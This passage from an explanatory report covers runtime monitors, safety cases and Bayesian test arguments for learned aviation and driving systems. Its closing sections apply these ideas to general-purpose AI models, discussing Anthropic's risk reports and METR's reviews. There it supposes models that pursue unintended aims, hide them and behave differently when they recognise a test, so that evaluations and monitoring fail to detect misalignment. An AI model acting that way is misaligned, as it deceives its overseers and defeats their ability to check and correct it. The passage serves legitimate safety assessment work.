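Engineers can also monitor the network's inputs and raise an alarm when an image looks unlike the training data. Cofer lists such detectors among the useful tools for trustworthy machine learning, and He and Schumann combine statistical analysis with a runtime monitor for a camera network that guides a drone along a runway. These monitors can flag conditions missing from the training images, such as a wet evening. However, the network can still misread an image that resembles the training data, so the evidence for such a detector is statistical. Engineers can also subtract a conformal bound on the camera's error from every distance estimate, which makes the guarantee probabilistic.

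### Late and unnecessary interventions

The monitor must act earlier if the brakes respond slowly or if the designer allows for worse road conditions. If the car's brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the distance at which the monitor must stop the network from accelerating rises from 36 to 42 metres. If the guarantee must also hold on a wet road, where braking is half as strong, the distance rises to about 76 metres. A monitor set to that distance would often intervene on a dry road when there was no danger.

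False alarms add up because the monitor checks so often. A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks will raise one about every 28 hours. If the network makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, the monitor will intervene unnecessarily about 360 times for each time it is needed. Each intervention has its own risk, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

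ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching between controllers, but it lets them choose the figures. An explicit aim of the Collins taxiing design was to avoid unnecessary stops while a monitor was still available. A gradual filter, such as the one on the X-62, reduces the harm from each intervention but intervenes over a wider range of conditions.

It is hard to measure whether the whole arrangement makes a vehicle safer. *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* (Neogi, Young and Dill, 2022) makes this point about runtime monitoring and other techniques at NASA, and proposes a measure of their effectiveness. An overall measure would have to include the accidents that interventions cause as well as those they prevent, much as the designers of ACAS X count induced near mid-air collisions.

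A monitor also enforces only the properties that its designers gave it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduced random faults into the high-level commands of simulated cars and found that vehicle-level safety checks alone were not enough to ensure that the cars carried out their tasks correctly. The same held when a learned driving policy issued the commands. An ambulance, for example, could keep a safe distance from everything around it and still take the wrong road.

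### Systems with no safe backup

The more a backup has to do, the harder it is to keep it simple enough for engineers to prove. A backup can stop a taxiing aircraft, but it has to keep an airborne one flying. On a motorway, stopping in a live lane may be more dangerous than continuing, so the backup has to steer to the hard shoulder, which requires it to detect other traffic.

AVSI is an aerospace research group whose members include the FAA, Airbus and Boeing. When it released its *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020), it listed as an open question whether simplex monitors can work for all uses of machine learning, including very complex ones, and under what conditions they cannot.

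The braking example suggests that the design fails if the vehicle can enter a state from which no provable controller can recover, and if the monitor cannot recognise in time that the vehicle is nearing that state. A landing shows both problems. At 200 feet, a conventional autopilot can usually abandon the approach and climb away. A few feet above the ground, with the aircraft drifting towards the edge of the runway, it may be too late to climb away, so the monitor has to detect the drift earlier. At an airport without radio guidance, it may have only the camera to do so.

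ASTM's coverage rule excludes the network from such states. For a landing system, that could mean handing control to the pilot at 200 feet. This keeps the aircraft within what the proof covers, but the operator loses the network for the part of the landing where it was most wanted. To keep the network in control down to the runway, an applicant has to supply evidence about the network itself.

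## Safety cases that combine several kinds of evidence

Evidence about a neural network used to land an aircraft could include a proof about part of its behaviour, simulated approaches, flight tests and monitoring in service. Each would support a different claim, and the applicant would still have to explain why the claims together show that the aircraft is safe enough. A safety case provides this explanation as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

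Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators, who had mainly followed detailed rules, now had to argue that their own platforms were safe. Developers of railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft also write safety cases, and the UN regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to provide one.

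### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the aircraft stays on the runway". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a proof or a test report. An argument explains why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims imply a larger one. Authors often draw the safety case as a tree, with the overall claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

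An applicant seeking approval for a network like VerticalCAS might claim that, within the stated domain, the equipment removes at least 95% of the risk of a near mid-air collision. Four smaller claims could support this overall claim.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder flies level and the pilot follows the advice as assumed, no near mid-air collision happens | Closed-loop proof | A mistake in the specification, the equations or the verifier |
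| In realistic traffic, including pilots who react late or not at all, the risk ratio is below 5% | Simulation | Traffic or pilots unlike those in the model |
| The equipment gives the same advice as the network in the proof and the simulation, and its sensors are as accurate as assumed | Tests on the target hardware and in flight | Conditions that nobody tested |
| The operator will notice if traffic, pilots or sensors depart from the assumptions | Monitoring in service | A change that nobody thought to measure |

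The proof does not apply to an intruder that climbs. The simulation includes climbing intruders, but it gives only an average rate. Both rely on models, so the applicant needs tests to check that the results hold for the real equipment. Monitoring is necessary because traffic and pilots' habits can change after approval.

Writing the argument out also shows which parts of it a new fact affects. If airline records show that pilots follow 62% of advisories instead of 90%, the proof still holds, because it applies only when the pilot obeys. But the simulated risk ratio would rise. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's figures for TCAS it reached 4.6%, which would leave almost no margin below 5%.

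A tree does not show which branches its authors forgot. For example, all four claims could be true of equipment whose alerts distract pilots during landing and cause a different kind of accident.

### AMLAS and UL 4600

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, gives developers of learned systems a starting structure for a safety case. It divides the work on a learned component into six stages: setting the scope, writing the safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has a template for part of the safety case, and developers fill in the template with their own claims and evidence.

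In one of the York team's examples, a car must detect pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. Engineers turn this into requirements on the network, such as placing a pedestrian within five pixels of the true position in the image. They must then argue that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced for that purpose, and verify the model on data its developers have not used. AMLAS allows both testing and formal verification at that stage. It assumes that engineers have already derived the right requirement for the component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, a step the York team covers in separate guidance.

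The American safety organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, in 2020. Phil Koopman was its main author. The standard requires a safety case for the whole product and an independent assessment of that case, but sets no pass mark for any test. It lists hazards, design questions and common mistakes in reasoning, and the developer must address each item or explain why it does not apply. These lists partly solve the problem of branches forgotten in the safety argument, at least for hazards that somebody has already thought of.

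UL 4600 also ties claims to measurements taken in service, called safety performance indicators. If a safety case depends on the car detecting 99.9% of cyclists within a certain distance, the developer monitors the detection rate and treats a shortfall as evidence that the claim is false, even if no cyclist has been hurt.

### From a safety target to a test score

A safety case for a learned system has to connect a score that engineers can measure on the network to a target set for the whole aircraft. Pai does this for the "No Entry" sign detector, whose safety assessment allows two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six, so it fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability m, the probability of failure is

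P(no alert) = Σ C(12, k) · mᵏ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ

where k runs from 7 to 12 and C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result reaches the allowed two in 10,000 when m is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin, which brings the failure probability down to about one in 20,000. A network that misses one image in ten can therefore be good enough for a target that looks 500 times stricter. Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent images would be enough to check the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points at 99.9% confidence.

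The calculation is valid only if misses are independent of one another. Suppose that low sun blinds the camera throughout one taxi operation in 1,000. The average miss rate would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the network could still pass its test. But the system would miss at least one sign in 1,000, five times the permitted rate. The safety case therefore also needs a claim about how often misses come in long runs, supported by tests that count whole approaches instead of single images.

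### How confidence in a proof reduces testing

An assessor can also combine proof and testing in one calculation. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed how in 2012 for a system with two channels, one of them simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. A learned controller with a proved monitor fits this description. Let p be the probability that the network makes a dangerous mistake in a randomly chosen encounter, and q the probability that the monitor contains any fault that could make it miss one. Then

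P(accident in an encounter) ≤ p · q

Earlier attempts to multiply the channels' failure rates failed because difficult inputs tend to make both channels fail at once. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by multiplying the network's failure rate by the probability that the monitor has a fault, since whether it has one does not depend on the input. They also make the worst-case assumption that a faulty monitor misses all of the network's mistakes.

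If the network errs in one encounter in 10,000 and the assessor is 99.9% sure that the monitor has no fault, the bound is one accident in 10 million encounters. This bound is an average over a 99.9% probability that the whole fleet never has such an accident and a 0.1% probability that it could have one in every 10,000 encounters until someone grounds it.

Both channels may share a flaw, such as a hazard that the engineers of both overlooked. Littlewood and Rushby suggest assigning a probability C to such shared flaws and assuming that both channels always fail if one exists, so the bound becomes C + (1 − C)pq. If C is only one in 100,000, the bound in the example becomes a hundred times larger.

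#### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian calculation needs a prior, a statement of how likely the assessor considered each possible failure rate before testing. Few assessors could defend a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues set out in 2011, the assessor states only a limited belief and calculates with whichever full prior consistent with that belief gives the most pessimistic result.

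Suppose the assessor is willing to say only that a component is free of faults with probability θ, and wants to show that its failure rate is no higher than b per hour. The most pessimistic way to distribute the remaining probability is to put all of it just above b, where a failure-free test is least able to expose it. After t failure-free hours, Bayes' theorem gives

confidence that the rate is at most b = θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−bt))

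Setting this to 95% gives the required test time:

t = (1/b) · ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)

| Prior probability of no faults | Failure-free hours for 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free hours for 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 514,000 | 5.1 billion |
| 50% | 294,000 | 2.9 billion |
| 80% | 156,000 | 1.6 billion |
| 90% | 75,000 | 750 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

Without a prior, the 3/t bound required 300,000 hours of testing for the first target. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the component has no faults needs a quarter as many hours, which ten test units could complete in under a year. With the same prior, the strictest target still requires 750 million hours, which would take the fleet of 10,000 aircraft considered earlier 25 years. If the assessor is 95% sure at the start, the calculation requires no testing, because the prior alone provides the required confidence.

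A belief that a component has no faults can also support a claim about a fleet's whole life, which test hours alone cannot. A component without faults never fails, however long it flies. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the component has no faults can therefore be at least 90% confident that the fleet will complete its life without a failure, provided that testing reveals none. A single failure during testing would invalidate this argument, since it would prove that the component has a fault.

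#### Where the prior could come from

A formal proof is the most natural source, and the remaining doubt is the probability that the proof does not apply to the real component. An assessor might allow 1% for a bug in the verifier, 1% for a difference between the proved network and the program in the aircraft, 3% for wrong assumptions about sensors or pilots, and 5% for a wrong or incomplete specification. These add up to 10%, so θ is at least 90%.

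None of those figures was measured. The doubt assigned to the specification may be too low, because one of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested with Reluplex turned out to be a poor specification. If the total doubt were 20% instead of 10%, the testing time would double. The applicant can reduce some of the doubts with separate work, for example by running a second verifier or having a small checked program confirm a proof certificate.

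A camera network known to make mistakes has a θ of zero, so the method can help only with a part that might have no faults, such as the network's monitor. A variant that Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied to driverless cars in 2019 starts instead from confidence that the failure rate is below a very low value. This starting point is more realistic for a network but harder to justify, because a proof cannot directly provide that confidence.

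### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe beside one of the tanks. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

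Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems handed it over with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, and QinetiQ endorsed it without checking it properly.

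Three decades of service without such a fire was real evidence, but engineers had added in-flight refuelling only in 1982, so part of the record came from an earlier version of the design. A reader could have found this gap by asking which claim the record supported and for which version.

#### Criticisms and replies

Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at MIT, argues that the method itself leads to this kind of failure, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is dangerous. Haddon-Cave kept the method but proposed calling the result a "risk case" and wanted it to be short enough for the people who operate the equipment to use.

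Supporters of safety cases have tried to build opposing arguments into them. In the approach that Bloomfield and Rushby call Assurance 2.0, authors record specific reasons why a claim might be false, called "defeaters", and must answer each one. This helps if someone with enough time and independence looks for the defeaters. It would have done little to improve the Nimrod safety case, because the adviser did not check the existing argument.

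Another objection is that nobody can measure how much confidence a whole safety case deserves. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen proposed methods for calculating it and found examples in which each could give an implausible answer. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids part of this problem by using one narrow claim and a pessimistic prior, but someone still has to choose θ. The method is most useful for showing how much a conclusion depends on that choice. If lowering θ from 90% to 80% would reverse the decision, the assessor knows that there was too little testing.

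### Safety arguments for general-purpose AI models

Some AI companies now publish similar arguments about models that hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. These models lack much of what supports a safety case for a collision avoidance network. Nobody has a full specification of acceptable behaviour for a system that will attempt almost any request. Its operating profile changes whenever users find new uses for it or a developer connects it to new tools, and some users search for inputs that make it misbehave. Verifiers cannot prove useful properties of networks this large, although advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI hope to eventually obtain guarantees for general systems.

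Billions of conversations can still give good statistical evidence about common faults, but they give much less about catastrophes, which are rare, or about a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Every bound from sampling assumes that test cases resemble cases in use, and such a model would break that assumption. The product rule for a proved monitor rarely helps either, because many monitors are learned classifiers with known errors. A sandbox, conventional software that restricts what a model can reach, is a better candidate for proof.

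In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments that an AI system is safe into four groups. A developer can argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would not try, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it no longer holds once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

#### Anthropic's argument

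An early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), concluded that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a much longer argument with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that known misalignment is expected to do little harm, and that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", and downgraded an earlier assessment because it had discovered an eleven-month gap in one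 of its chemical and biological safeguards. An indicator of the kind UL 4600 requires, tied to the claim that the safeguard was working, might have exposed the gap sooner.

Four lines of evidence support the claim about unnoticed misalignment:

- experience with earlier models
- experiments with training designed to produce misalignment
- a review of how the company trained the current models
- tests of the models' behaviour

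Anthropic judges that each of the four lines of evidence makes such misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining them this way is reasonable if they are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason. But a model that hides its aims well could mislead the tests and also have gone unnoticed in earlier versions, and the four lines would then provide little more evidence than one. The limitations Anthropic lists include that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes and that their capabilities could change suddenly with scale.

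#### METR's review

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded, as their best guess, that Anthropic was right and that the risk had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. In Clymer's terms, they accepted the argument that the models were too weak, an argument that will no longer hold as models improve.

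They nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", partly because they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the methods would usually miss a high one. Suppose an assessor initially puts the probability of high risk at 20%. If the methods always return "low" when the risk is low, but also do so 90% of the time when it is high, a result of "low" reduces that probability only to 18%.

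Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters for the claims that monitoring would limit the harm from a misaligned model. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change.

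METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from models automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. In a staff survey, for example, the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's agreement depended on information that had appeared since the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

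An aviation authority would not approve a product on those terms, because it requires the applicant's evidence to support the conclusion, even if the conclusion happens to be right.

#### What assessors can see and do

Outside assessors of AI models also depend on the developer for access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but readers have to trust its judgement on much of the underlying evidence.

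Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, draws on experience of METR's investigations to argue that checking companies' safety cases is premature, because the claims are too general to confirm or refute and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra proposes that outside investigators form their own hypotheses, look for evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the investigators. This would also reduce confirmation bias, since the investigators would not start from the developer's preferred conclusion.

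Aircraft makers also keep much of their evidence confidential, but the certifying authority can demand to see it and refuse approval if it is not convinced. METR has neither power, so the consequences of a weak case depend largely on the developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's current safety policy has dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.
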